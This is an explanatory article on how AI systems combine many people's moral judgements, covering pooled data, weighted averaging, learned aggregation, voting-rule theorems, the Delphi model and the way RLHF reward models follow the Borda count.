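# Combining many people's ethical judgements into one AI system's values: pooled data, weighted averages and learned aggregation

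## Three ways to combine ethical judgements, and how to judge them

In work on artificial intelligence, aggregating ethical judgements means combining many people's views of right and wrong into one set of values that a machine can act on. The problem arises when a single system serves people who disagree, such as a chatbot that answers questions about abortion or a program that matches donated kidneys to patients. A system's contributors are the people, groups or other sources whose judgements go into it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the system needs a single view to act on, even when its contributors disagree, and that society has no single aggregate view for a designer to find. Different methods of combining the same opinions give different results.

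Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences become a collective decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the eighteenth century, and it took off in the twentieth with Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Most of the vocabulary for judging how AI systems combine people's ethical judgements comes from this field.

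### Two reasons to combine

One reason to consult many people is that each of them makes mistakes. In the lecture slides *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer models people as having noisy copies of one correct moral concept, and suggests that a combined system might do better than any single person because individuals' errors get "voted out". For example, if three contributors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time. But if each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 22% of the time, so this argument for combining judgements depends on the contributors being decent judges individually.

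The other reason to combine judgements is that people hold different values, and somebody has to decide how much say each of them gets. Averaging does not uncover a hidden answer in this case. Baum calls this the procedural justification (people should have a say in decisions that affect them) and points out that it is in tension with the appeal to wise crowds. Claiming that a crowd gets *better* results requires a standard of "better" from outside the crowd, and the procedural argument was meant to avoid imposing such a standard.

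The reason people disagree makes a practical difference to minorities. If one judgement in five goes against the rest because of error, the system should discard it. If the cause is a difference in values, that one in five may come from a group of people whom the system will now overrule every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons for assuming that disagreement is error. This method treats the people who supply the comparisons as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. The paper grants that this has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree. Where they don't, fitting one score to everybody's answers amounts to choosing between them without showing how the choice is made.

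### The three ways, on one question

*Dataset aggregation*, or pooling, merges all contributors' judgements into one training set and fits one model to it, usually without recording who said what. *Weighted averaging* estimates each contributor's values separately, then combines the estimates using stated weights. Each estimate is often a preference vector, a list of numbers measuring how much the contributor cares about each feature of an option. For lies, the vector might contain −3 for harm to the listener and +1 for feelings spared. *Learned aggregation* trains a model to do all or an essential part of the combining, either from examples or by optimising for a goal.

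The only difference between pooling and weighted averaging can be whether the model receives a description of the person judging. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts a person's rating from a question, a possible answer and a description of that person. A designer can then simulate a representative sample of people and combine their predicted ratings by whatever rule seems fair. Without the description, the same model is an ordinary pooled one. Conitzer and colleagues want to keep the description because a pooled model is vulnerable to strategic misreporting and to the over-representation of some groups among the judges.

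Suppose three contributors judge whether a particular lie is wrong. Contributor A supplies 80 judgements, all "wrong", while B and C supply 10 each, all "acceptable".

Under pooling, the training set holds 100 judgements, of which 80 are "wrong". A model trained with the standard prediction loss learns the probability *p* of "wrong" that minimises −80 log *p* − 20 log(1 − *p*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 80/*p* = 20/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.8. Pooling weights each contributor by their share of the data, so A gets a weight of four-fifths for supplying four-fifths of the judgements, even though nobody chose that weight.

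Weighted averaging combines the estimated views of three people instead of a hundred separate judgements. A's estimated view is 1 ("wrong"), and B's and C's are 0 ("acceptable"). With equal weights, the average is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or one third, so the verdict is "acceptable".

For learned aggregation, suppose training has produced a rule that gives A a weight of 0.6 in medical cases and 0.2 in social ones, with B and C splitting the remainder. Perhaps A is a nurse whose views on medical lies tended to match those of a hospital ethics panel in the training examples. The rule then classes a lie to a patient about a diagnosis as wrong, with a score of 0.6, and a lie about liking a birthday present as acceptable, with a score of 0.2. This may well seem the most sensible of the results. But the panel is in effect a fourth, unacknowledged contributor, because its opinions determined how much each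 person's judgement counts in each kind of case.

| Way of combining | Weight on A | Combined figure for "wrong" | Verdict at a cut-off of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.8, set by the volume of data | 0.8 | wrong |
| Weighted averaging, equal weights | 1/3, set by the designer | 1/3 | acceptable |
| Learned aggregation, medical lie | 0.6, set by training | 0.6 | wrong |
| Learned aggregation, social lie | 0.2, set by training | 0.2 | acceptable |

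Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a public example of something close to A's dominance. Tay learned how to behave from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority who engaged with it repeatedly taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. Baum thinks giving each individual one vote might have worked better.

Equal weights also have a problem. If B and C are two accounts belonging to one person, that person can outvote A. Conitzer and colleagues list protection against such duplicates among the properties that matter when people vote over the internet. Democratic theory usually requires anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots, and any unequal weighting violates this. But Conitzer and colleagues allow that an AI developer might have reason to weight evaluators unequally, for instance when some have more experience or when several are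 repeating the same source.

With learned aggregation, the weights may not be visible. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews voting rules and other mechanisms that researchers train from data. It describes the loss function (the quantity that training drives down) as an implicit aggregation rule, and properties such as robustness as "learned—but fragile". Its discussion of trained auctions shows how that fragility arises. Designers penalise the network for the largest gain that any bidder could make by lying. To compute that penalty, the training procedure must search for the most profitable lie. The search can miss it, and the finished auction then looks safe until a more thorough search finds the lie.

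### How far one contributor can move the result

Manipulability is the extent to which a contributor can move the result in their favour by misrepresenting their view. Suppose three people rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 10, and the system refuses to perform it if the combined score is at least 5. Their honest scores are 2, 4 and 6, so the mean is 4 and the system goes ahead. But if the person whose honest score is 6 wants the system to refuse and reports 10 instead, the mean rises to about 5.33 and the system refuses. The median, or middle score, stays at 4 despite the exaggeration.

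People can also exaggerate downwards. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a chatbot's answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. By reporting 0, they pull the mean from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median would have stayed at 6.

The median resists manipulation because contributors who misreport their scores can only move it away from their real view. Someone whose score is above the median doesn't change it by reporting a higher one. They could shift it only by reporting a score below it, which would move the result further from what they want. The same holds in reverse for someone below the median, and the person at the median already has the result they want. A rule is strategyproof if no contributor can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof only if preferences are single-peaked, meaning each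 person has one favourite point on the scale and likes results less the further they fall from it on either side.

The more people contribute, the less any one of them can shift the mean by exaggerating. Changing one report by *d* points moves the mean of *n* equally weighted reports by *d*/*n*, so with a thousand contributors and a 10-point scale, nobody can shift the mean by more than 0.01 points alone. Exaggeration is mostly a concern with small panels, heavily weighted contributors and groups who coordinate.

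Medians are not always the best choice, for two reasons. First, the median ignores strength of feeling. If the person who gave the highest score truly thought the act deserved a 10, the result would still be 4. Second, medians can be inconsistent across linked questions, as Conitzer shows with three voters who compare environmental harms. The voters say that one bag of landfill trash is as bad as burning 2, 1 and 3 gallons of gasoline, and that burning one gallon is as bad as clearing 100, 300 and 200 square metres of forest. Each voter is consistent, so they equate a bag of trash with clearing 200, 300 and 600 square metres. The medians are 2 gallons per bag, 200 square metres per gallon and 300 square metres per bag, but multiplying the first two gives 400 square metres per bag. A system that used these medians would therefore equate a bag of trash with clearing either 300 or 400 square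 metres of forest, depending on whether it compared the two directly or through gasoline.

### When contributors rank instead of score

Many systems collect rankings or comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. Combining rankings needs a voting rule, and the choice of rule can decide everything. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters and three options:

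| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

Under the Borda count, an option scores a point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins. (Under idealised conditions, reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, rank those answers much as the Borda count would.) Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. It removes C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Comparing the options in pairs gives a cycle, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranked pairs method breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, A over B, and elects B. The same 23 ballots therefore produce a different winner under each of the three rules,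 none of which looks absurd.

A minimal requirement for a rule is unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined result should too. Arrow's theorem, from 1951, shows that with at least three options, only a dictatorship can respect unanimity, accept every possible set of individual rankings, always return a consistent collective ranking, and order any two options solely by how people rank those two. In a dictatorship, one fixed person's strict preferences always prevail. Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson to be that a designer who wants to avoid dictators and vetoes has to give up the condition about pairs, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

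Arrow's framework uses only rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow saw no sense in adding one person's strength of preference to another's. Averaging scores such as 2, 4 and 6 avoids the theorem because the scores include strength of preference, but it has to assume that one person's 6 means the same as another's. This is a real problem in ethics because many people, as Baum notes, hold some values as sacred and refuse to trade them off at any rate. If two such people hold opposing values, the averaging rule has to combine infinite strengths in opposite directions, and a designer who caps the strengths misrepresents both people.

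Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a companion result on manipulation. If a rule picks a single winner from rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or some contributor can sometimes gain by misreporting. The theorem assumes that people may hold any ranking, so it does not apply to the median on a single-peaked scale. It also does not apply to a straight majority vote on a yes-or-no question, because only two outcomes are possible.

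The 23-voter example shows how both theorems apply to the Borda count. Suppose that two of the nine people who rank B, C, A report B, A, C instead. C drops from 25 points to 23, A rises to 22, and B stays at 24, so B wins, as those two wanted. The collective order of B and C has changed because two people moved A, even though all 23 ballots still order B and C as they did before.

Random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie by picking one contributor by lottery and following that person's preference. A report matters only if its author is drawn, so nobody gains by naming anything but their true favourite. Gibbard showed in 1977 that with three or more options, any lottery rule on rankings that is strategyproof, respects unanimity and treats everyone alike must be random dictatorship. Given the false report in the earlier example, it would return "wrong" one time in three. It is a separate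 question whether anyone would accept an AI system that draws lots over ethics, and how much accuracy the method would lose on real choices.

### Decisions that come before the arithmetic

All of this assumes that A, B and C are the right people to ask and that "wrong" or "acceptable" captures what they think. Baum separates three decisions that designers of any such system have to make. *Standing* is which people count, and whether future generations, animals or AI systems do too. *Measurement* is how the designers find out what those who count believe. *Aggregation* is how they combine the answers.

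Driverless cars show how much can depend on decisions that involve no voting rule, such as who has standing and how to measure their views. A car that learns its habits from its occupants gives standing to them but not to the people who breathe its exhaust. Baum cites a study that found a 13% spread in energy use per mile, depending on how engineers program the car to drive. If an environmentalist drives fast, her driving will suggest that she values speed, while her answers to a questionnaire will suggest that she values clean air. Either could be taken as her real view. In 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, the annual discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity, partly because the researchers measured them differently.

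Baum argues that designers can't leave these choices to the machine, because any process for deciding whose views count must already count somebody's. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. This seems right, but it is only an objection to designers who hope to stay neutral. Designers who admit to making the three decisions can still combine people's views, and they can make those decisions well or badly.

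There is a prior question about what the combining is for. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of response to moral disagreement:

- A *moral solution* applies a moral theory or set of principles and largely ignores who disagrees with whom. The principles might be human rights, if nearly everyone accepts them, or whatever people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society.
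- A *compromise solution* takes the conflicting views as inputs and looks for a fair settlement. Voting rules belong here.
- An *epistemic solution* treats the views as evidence about what is morally true, and acts on the resulting probabilities.

Moral disagreement is harder to handle than most other disagreements because it is unclear whether it resembles a dispute about facts or a conflict of preferences. In those other cases the appropriate response is usually obvious. If two friends disagree about whether the cinema is open, there is a correct answer and their opinions are evidence about it. If one wants to ski and the other to snorkel, neither is wrong and they need a compromise. Robinson assumes for the sake of argument that moral facts exist, and still finds that compromise could be the right way to proceed when people disagree about them.

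The choice can change the verdict even when the numbers stay the same. In the lie example, equal weighting gave one third for "wrong". If that figure is treated as a vote share, "wrong" loses two to one and the system may lie. Treating it as evidence means there is a one-in-three chance that lying would be wrong, so the system must also consider the stakes. If telling a wrongful lie would be more than twice as bad as withholding an acceptable one, lying has the greater expected harm and the system should tell the truth. Robinson describes the same reasoning for a couple who disagree about whether they must give their holiday money to charity. A decider might tell them to give if it thinks they are as likely as not to have that duty, and that failing in it would be much worse than giving needlessly.

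Robinson finds moral solutions the weakest of the three, since they either impose a contested theory or give no guidance where people disagree. Neither compromise nor evidence is better in general. Robinson proposes choosing, case by case, the design with the least moral risk, meaning how likely it is to get things morally wrong and how much would be lost if it did. This is sensible but hard to apply, because people who disagree about ethics will also disagree about which mistakes are grave. Robinson acknowledges that such design choices are hard to weigh and leaves the problem open.

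Three questions help in judging any particular system. The first is whom the result represents. Representativeness is how closely the combined result reflects the people it is meant to stand for, including minorities. A large number of contributors does not guarantee it. The pooled verdict on the lie, for example, rested on 100 judgements but reflected one person out of three. The second question is who could distort the result. Exaggerated scores, extra accounts and sheer volume can each distort it under some rules but not others, and the people who choose the weights or the training examples can change it without misreporting anything. The third is what happens to disagreement. A system that answers only "wrong" or "acceptable" gives the same reply whether its contributors split 80 to 20 or agree completely. One that states the split, or hands close cases to a person, lets its users see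 that somebody objected.

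## Delphi: one model trained on merged sets of moral judgements

Delphi is a language model that gives short moral verdicts on situations users type in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on about 1.7 million examples of moral judgement pooled from existing datasets. For example, it responds to "ignoring a phone call from my friend" with "it's rude". The public sent the online demo more than four million queries.

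The idea behind Delphi came from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed asking many people to judge many moral cases and looking for patterns in their answers. Jiang and colleagues argue that society has not settled on general moral principles, and that scientists should not impose their own choice of principles on a machine. They call Delphi *descriptive* because it is meant to predict people's moral judgements, not to establish what is right. Much of the argument about Delphi is over whether a pooled model can limit itself to prediction.

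### How the Norm Bank was built

The merged training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines five datasets, though some accounts say four. One of the five, SCRUPLES, supplied only comparisons between pairs of actions. The team did not regard comparison as Delphi's intended use, so most of the paper is about the other four.

| Source dataset | What people had judged | Examples in the Norm Bank | Share |
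|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday actions, through rules of thumb | 1,449,134 | 86.7% |
| Moral Stories | Actions that follow or break a norm | 144,000 | 8.6% |
| SCRUPLES | Which of two actions is worse | 28,296 | 1.7% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Whether online posts are offensive or lewd | 28,242 | 1.7% |
| ETHICS (short everyday scenarios) | Clear-cut acts, right or wrong | 20,948 | 1.3% |

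Social Chemistry dominates Delphi because it supplied the most data, much as contributor A dominated the verdict on the lie. Its true share is arguably higher, because the norms in Moral Stories also came from Social Chemistry. Social Chemistry took its situations from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the advice column *Dear Abby*. One of the forums is "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault.

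The sources recorded judgements in different ways, so for the main part of the Norm Bank the team converted each judgement into a written query, answered by a category and a short phrase. The categories were positive, negative and discretionary, meaning up to the individual. Social Chemistry's crowdworkers had written rules such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am", so the action became the query and "it's rude" the answer. ETHICS had only two labels and no phrases, so the team drew phrases from a list they had written. In Moral Stories, crowdworkers had written one action that followed a norm and one that broke it, which the team labelled "good" and "bad".

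The Social Bias Inference Corpus needed a bigger change. Its workers had said whether a post was offensive or lewd. The team labelled the act of posting it bad if the post was either of these and good if it was neither, although a worker who found a post inoffensive had not said that posting it was good.

Another 477,514 examples train Delphi to agree or disagree with a moral statement. The team semi-automatically reversed rules from Social Chemistry, producing statements that no contributor had written. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also appeared as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind".

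Conversion also changed how much each judgement counted. The team rephrased judgements so that Delphi would cope with different wordings. A Moral Stories action could appear alone, with its situation, or with its situation and the person's intention, and each of these could be a statement or a question. One judgement could therefore become six examples, while an ETHICS judgement had two forms. If the team used every form for every judgement, the 144,000 Moral Stories examples came from 24,000 judgements, and each judgement had three times the weight of one from ETHICS, as if the person who made it had three votes.

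The people who supplied the labels were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Jiang and colleagues took over their judgements unchanged. Disagreement among them had several fates:

- The makers of ETHICS kept some of it out from the start by choosing situations they expected not to divide people. They left out mercy killing and capital punishment.
- Conflicting labels that did reach the Norm Bank stayed there, but the training examples do not record who gave them.
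- For a later model, Delphi+, the team collected at least three people's answers to each of 78,131 queries from the public demo, and deliberately kept the answers that differed.

A system that outputs only its most likely answer gives only the most common judgement, even when its training set contains conflicting ones. Jiang and colleagues leave the task of showing a range of opinions to future work.

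### Training and tests

The team started from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours, or four passes through the data. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), who criticise the project in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, presume that the team used the standard prediction loss, which, as in the example of the lie, gives more weight to views with more judgements in the data.

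The original results date from 2021–22 and compare Delphi with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The best-known figures are 92.8% for Delphi and 60.2% for GPT-3 on unseen examples from the Norm Bank. They exaggerate the gap because they come from different measures. Delphi's figure is the average of two plausibility scores, 91.2% for free-form verdicts and 94.3% for yes-or-no answers. For each type of query, the team sampled 1,000 examples and asked three crowdworkers per example whether Delphi's verdict was plausible, then took the majority answer. GPT-3's figure is the average of two classification scores that it got without seeing any examples of the task. After seeing 30 examples, GPT-3 scored 82.8% on the same plausibility measure as Delphi, ten points below Delphi's score.

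The scores also depend on how many categories the test uses. When Delphi chose between positive, discretionary and negative, it matched the recorded category 80.4% of the time. GPT-3 scored 49.9% with 30 examples, and always guessing the most common category would have scored 40.6%. When the team merged "positive" with "discretionary", Delphi's score rose to 93.5%. The team reasonably argued that it hardly matters whether eating an apple is good or merely optional. But the merged score doesn't measure whether Delphi can distinguish what people approve of from what they would leave to the individual.

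Delphi could take context into account. The team wrote 259 situations in which added details changed the right answer, such as mowing the lawn late at night "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Delphi got 88.7% right, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 when given three examples and 72.6% when given thirty.

Some of Delphi's errors were strange. It classed practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 as okay and at 12:30 as rude. It condemned genocide but accepted it "if it creates jobs". Presumably hardly any contributor holds these views. A pooled model can return a verdict that no contributor gave, because it extrapolates from patterns of words to situations that no one has judged. A vote among contributors can return an unpopular verdict, but only one that someone cast.

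### The human rights probe

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote 38 statements of rights, such as "women have the right to equal pay", and made a version of each for 213 identities, from "homeless people" to "people from North Korea", for a total of 8,094 statements. They assumed that everyone should have every right and counted each wrong answer as bias, including any that came from Delphi misreading the sentence.

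Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The failure rate was 6.07% for identities defined by wealth or class, 2.96% for continents of origin, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", failures fell to about 0.2%. Many of the original errors may therefore have been descriptions of an unequal world. For example, "Poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a description of current conditions, which would be false in some places. Some failures remained for homeless people and people from North Korea.

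Delphi+ was also trained on those demo queries, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality. Its failure rate was 0.68% with the original wording and 0.14% with "should". But errors about religious groups rose from 0.22% to 0.44% with the original wording.

This probe does not measure how well Delphi represents its contributors. If most of them had denied some group a right, a model that reproduced their views would have failed it. Jiang and colleagues accept this, and say that crowdsourced judgements need correcting by principles of justice, as Rawls came to think by 1971. This is sensible, but it means that somebody other than the contributors decides which of their views to correct. A low failure rate on explicit statements of rights also does not show how Delphi treats the same groups in everyday situations, where prejudice is less obvious.

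### What agreement with the labels can show

High agreement with held-out labels shows that a model can predict what the same kind of annotator would say about the same kind of situation. It does not show that those annotators resemble any wider population, or that the model represents all of them. For example, if a group supplied 5% of the labels and always disagreed with the other annotators, a model that never matched that group could still match 95% of the labels. Delphi's plausibility test is looser still, because a verdict counted as a success even when one rater in three rejected it.

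Talat and colleagues say that even a model that fit the data perfectly would at most reproduce the spread of answers that a poll of the people who supplied the data would have found at the time. The first version of their paper, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), also challenged the claim that the Norm Bank held diverse moral views. In the source datasets that reported annotators' demographics, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. Merging five datasets adds variety of subject and format, but it adds little variety of outlook if all five recruited similar people.

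In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkir gave Delphi standardised morality questionnaires to see which moral principles its answers followed. The answers were not fully consistent, but they tended to mirror the principles associated with the demographic groups that had labelled the data. This is what one would expect from pooling, and it casts doubt on the hope that people's particular outlooks cancel out in a large enough crowd.

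### What changed in 2025

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It makes a narrower claim about whom Delphi represents. The abstract describes a system that predicts the judgements of "US participants", and the text says that the labels came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. It also cites evidence that Delphi agrees less well with people in non-English-speaking countries. With these statements, the researchers concede most of the argument about diversity.

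The new version adds two later OpenAI models to the comparison, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a model to predict moral judgements. That conclusion seems too strong, because the much weaker GPT-3 had reached 82.8% after seeing 30 examples. The test probably measures, in part, familiarity with the Norm Bank's way of answering. Both newer models are now outdated, so the comparison is of historical interest.

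The main technical addition is Delphi-Hybrid, which checks Delphi's verdicts against each other and against written rules. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it works as follows:

1. It rephrases the situation and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part, along with verdicts from rules based on ten moral principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".
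3. It marks the pairs of verdicts that contradict each other.
4. It searches for a set that keeps as many verdicts, and leaves as few contradictions, as possible.
5. It takes a majority vote among the verdicts that remain, which in this case is negative.

Step 4 gives a weight of 3 to Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases, and a weight of 1 to all other verdicts. The team chose these weights by testing them on development data. Delphi-Hybrid did 3.7 points better than Delphi on difficult queries from the public demo, but 2 points worse on the Norm Bank. This loss is unsurprising, since correcting a model away from the crowd's habits will sometimes make it worse at predicting the crowd. The benefit is that a user can trace the verdict to a rule or to one of Delphi's own answers, though still not to a contributor.

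### Objections and replies

Talat and colleagues first object that Delphi's accuracy means little unless the situations in the Norm Bank are representative of all those that call for moral judgement, and it is unclear how anyone could draw such a sample or recognise one. The descriptions are also short and lack context. In an experiment that Talat and colleagues cite, people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Delphi+ comes closest to answering the first objection, because it added questions that real users had asked. These brought in missing topics, but questions typed into a novelty website are not a representative sample either.

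They also object that the data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is medical advice. It returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both while pregnant and as a Mormon, though the first is a question of health and the second of religious rule. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues defended a broad definition, citing psychologists who see no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This is a reasonable defence of including judgements about rudeness in libraries, but not of including advice about allergies, which involves neither moral norms nor social conventions.

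The most serious objection is to inferring what is right from what people say. According to Talat and colleagues, a system that answers "it's wrong" makes a moral judgement, whatever its makers call it. They compare pooling with a famous contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Moral questions differ because nobody can check the answer as they could by weighing the ox. Prejudice against Roma people has majority support in parts of Europe, and a model trained on opinion there could present it as a moral judgement. They add that moral views change through argument, as they did over slavery, and that people cannot argue with an average.

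Among other replies in a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison would be better if Delphi gave percentages and described who answered, as a survey does, instead of giving a verdict such as "it's wrong". The team also used Delphi to choose the next sentences of computer-written stories, based on which options had the best moral scores. Human raters found the resulting stories more considerate. But this use goes beyond what a survey does, because the team was using the crowd's opinions to decide what another system would write.

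Jiang and colleagues also respond to the charge that a model built from conflicting judgements must contradict itself. They point out that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They are right that conflicting inputs can still lead to a consistent result. But they admit that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way those philosophical theories require, so their argument supports a possible successor more than it supports Delphi.

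Jiang and colleagues take no side on whether moral truth exists. If it does, they suggest, averaging many judgements might approach it, as averaging guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. But this requires people's errors to be independent, and people from similar backgrounds are likely to share some of them. If there is no moral truth, the average describes a group's opinions, and people outside the group need a further argument for following them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using Delphi for advice.

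Accountability remains a problem even if Delphi's verdicts are good. A crowdworker can defend a judgement or take it back, but Delphi combines the crowdworkers' judgements into new ones that no individual made. Talat and colleagues note that the workers neither control these verdicts nor know about them. If another system acted on a verdict, the person affected would have nobody to challenge about it.

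### Who could distort the data

One dishonest crowdworker would have had little effect on Delphi as a whole, since even a judgement that was turned into six training examples would be only six of 1.67 million. The effect could be larger on an unusual topic. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules of thumb for 104,000 situations, fewer than three per situation on average, so one or two people may have supplied most of the evidence on such a topic. The training examples have no names attached, so nobody working from the Norm Bank alone could find a prolific worker's labels and reduce their weight.

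The crowdworkers had little reason to lie, however, because they labelled the data for other projects before Delphi existed. Carelessness and shared prejudice were more likely problems. The incentives would be different if people knew their labels would govern a system they cared about.

Those who choose and convert the sources have far more influence. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views is itself a moral choice, and that a trained model can hide that choice. (This is not the Baum whose 2020 paper separates standing, measurement and aggregation.) In Delphi's case, the choices include using Reddit quarrels, leaving out divisive cases, counting an inoffensive post as good, and weighting each judgement by its number of rephrasings. Jiang and colleagues say that learning from examples reduces the influence of researchers' own values but can't remove it.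 Learning from examples does spare researchers from writing moral rules, but a user who sees only "it's rude" can't tell that any of these choices were made.

Delphi+ shows how much such choices can affect a model. The team chose extra questions, many of them about social identity, and the failure rate on the human rights probe fell by almost half. Most people would welcome that result, but a team with other aims could use the same method to move the model in another direction. The labelling method also favoured the existing model's answers. Annotators saw Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it only if they thought it was wrong, so anyone unsure or in a hurry could leave it unchanged.

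## Language models trained on pooled human preferences

The people who help to train chatbots mostly compare answers, whereas Delphi's contributors gave verdicts. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, which is easier than spelling out what makes an answer good. Developers pool these comparisons, usually anonymously, much as Delphi's makers pooled verdicts. Unlike pooled verdicts, pooled comparisons rank the answers by something close to the Borda count, a voting rule the developers may never have considered.

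### From comparisons to a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. Many annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developers merge the results into one dataset.
2. The developers train a reward model on this dataset, so that it gives higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

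The second step usually uses the 1952 Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer *y* has a score *r*(*y*), and that the chance that a person prefers *y* to *z* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

For each comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss is log(1 + e^(−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)))). The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the scores to make the total loss over all comparisons as small as possible. There is only one set of scores, so it has to fit everybody's choices at once.

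### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to tell a dying relative the truth about their illness. Answer A advises telling the relative everything, B advises asking how much they want to know, and C gives B's advice in clumsier words. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A.

With two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. A reward model trained on these people's comparisons will also score B highest.

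The proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out in their survey, assumes an unrestricted reward model, meaning one that can give each answer any score regardless of the others. It also assumes unlimited data. Suppose too that annotators compare every pair equally often. Raising A's score slightly changes the loss, for each rival answer, in proportion to the predicted share of people who prefer A minus the actual share. At the minimum these changes must cancel out, so

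σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) + σ(*r*(A) − *r*(C)) = 0.6 + 0.6.

The right-hand side is A's 120 Borda points divided by 100. The corresponding totals are 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Training therefore matches each answer's total predicted wins to its total actual wins, but it does not necessarily match the result for any particular pair.

Counting each answer's comparison with itself as half a win adds 0.5 to every total. The predicted total for an answer with score *t* is then *f*(*t*) = σ(*t* − *r*(A)) + σ(*t* − *r*(B)) + σ(*t* − *r*(C)). This function is the same for all three answers and always rises with *t*, so an answer with more Borda points must have a higher score.

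Solving the equations gives scores of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, where only the differences matter. These scores predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The model gets the most important comparison backwards because no set of three scores fits all the pairs. Ernst Zermelo had published the central equation by 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

The third step of RLHF can make a model give one answer almost every time, even if that answer's reward is only slightly higher than the others'. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(*kr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *k* is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If the original model gave the three answers equally often, after training with *k* = 1 it gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. With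 *k* = 10, it gives B 95% of the time.

Developers can skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO also follows the Borda count.

The outcome has some merit, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 people put A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness. If the 40 think A is cruel, B may well be the better answer for a chatbot to give. But B's victory depends on C being in the dataset, not on any such judgement.

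### What a near-copy can do

Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Adding C, a worse version of B, gives B 100 extra points and A only 60, even though the annotators' opinions of A and B have not changed.

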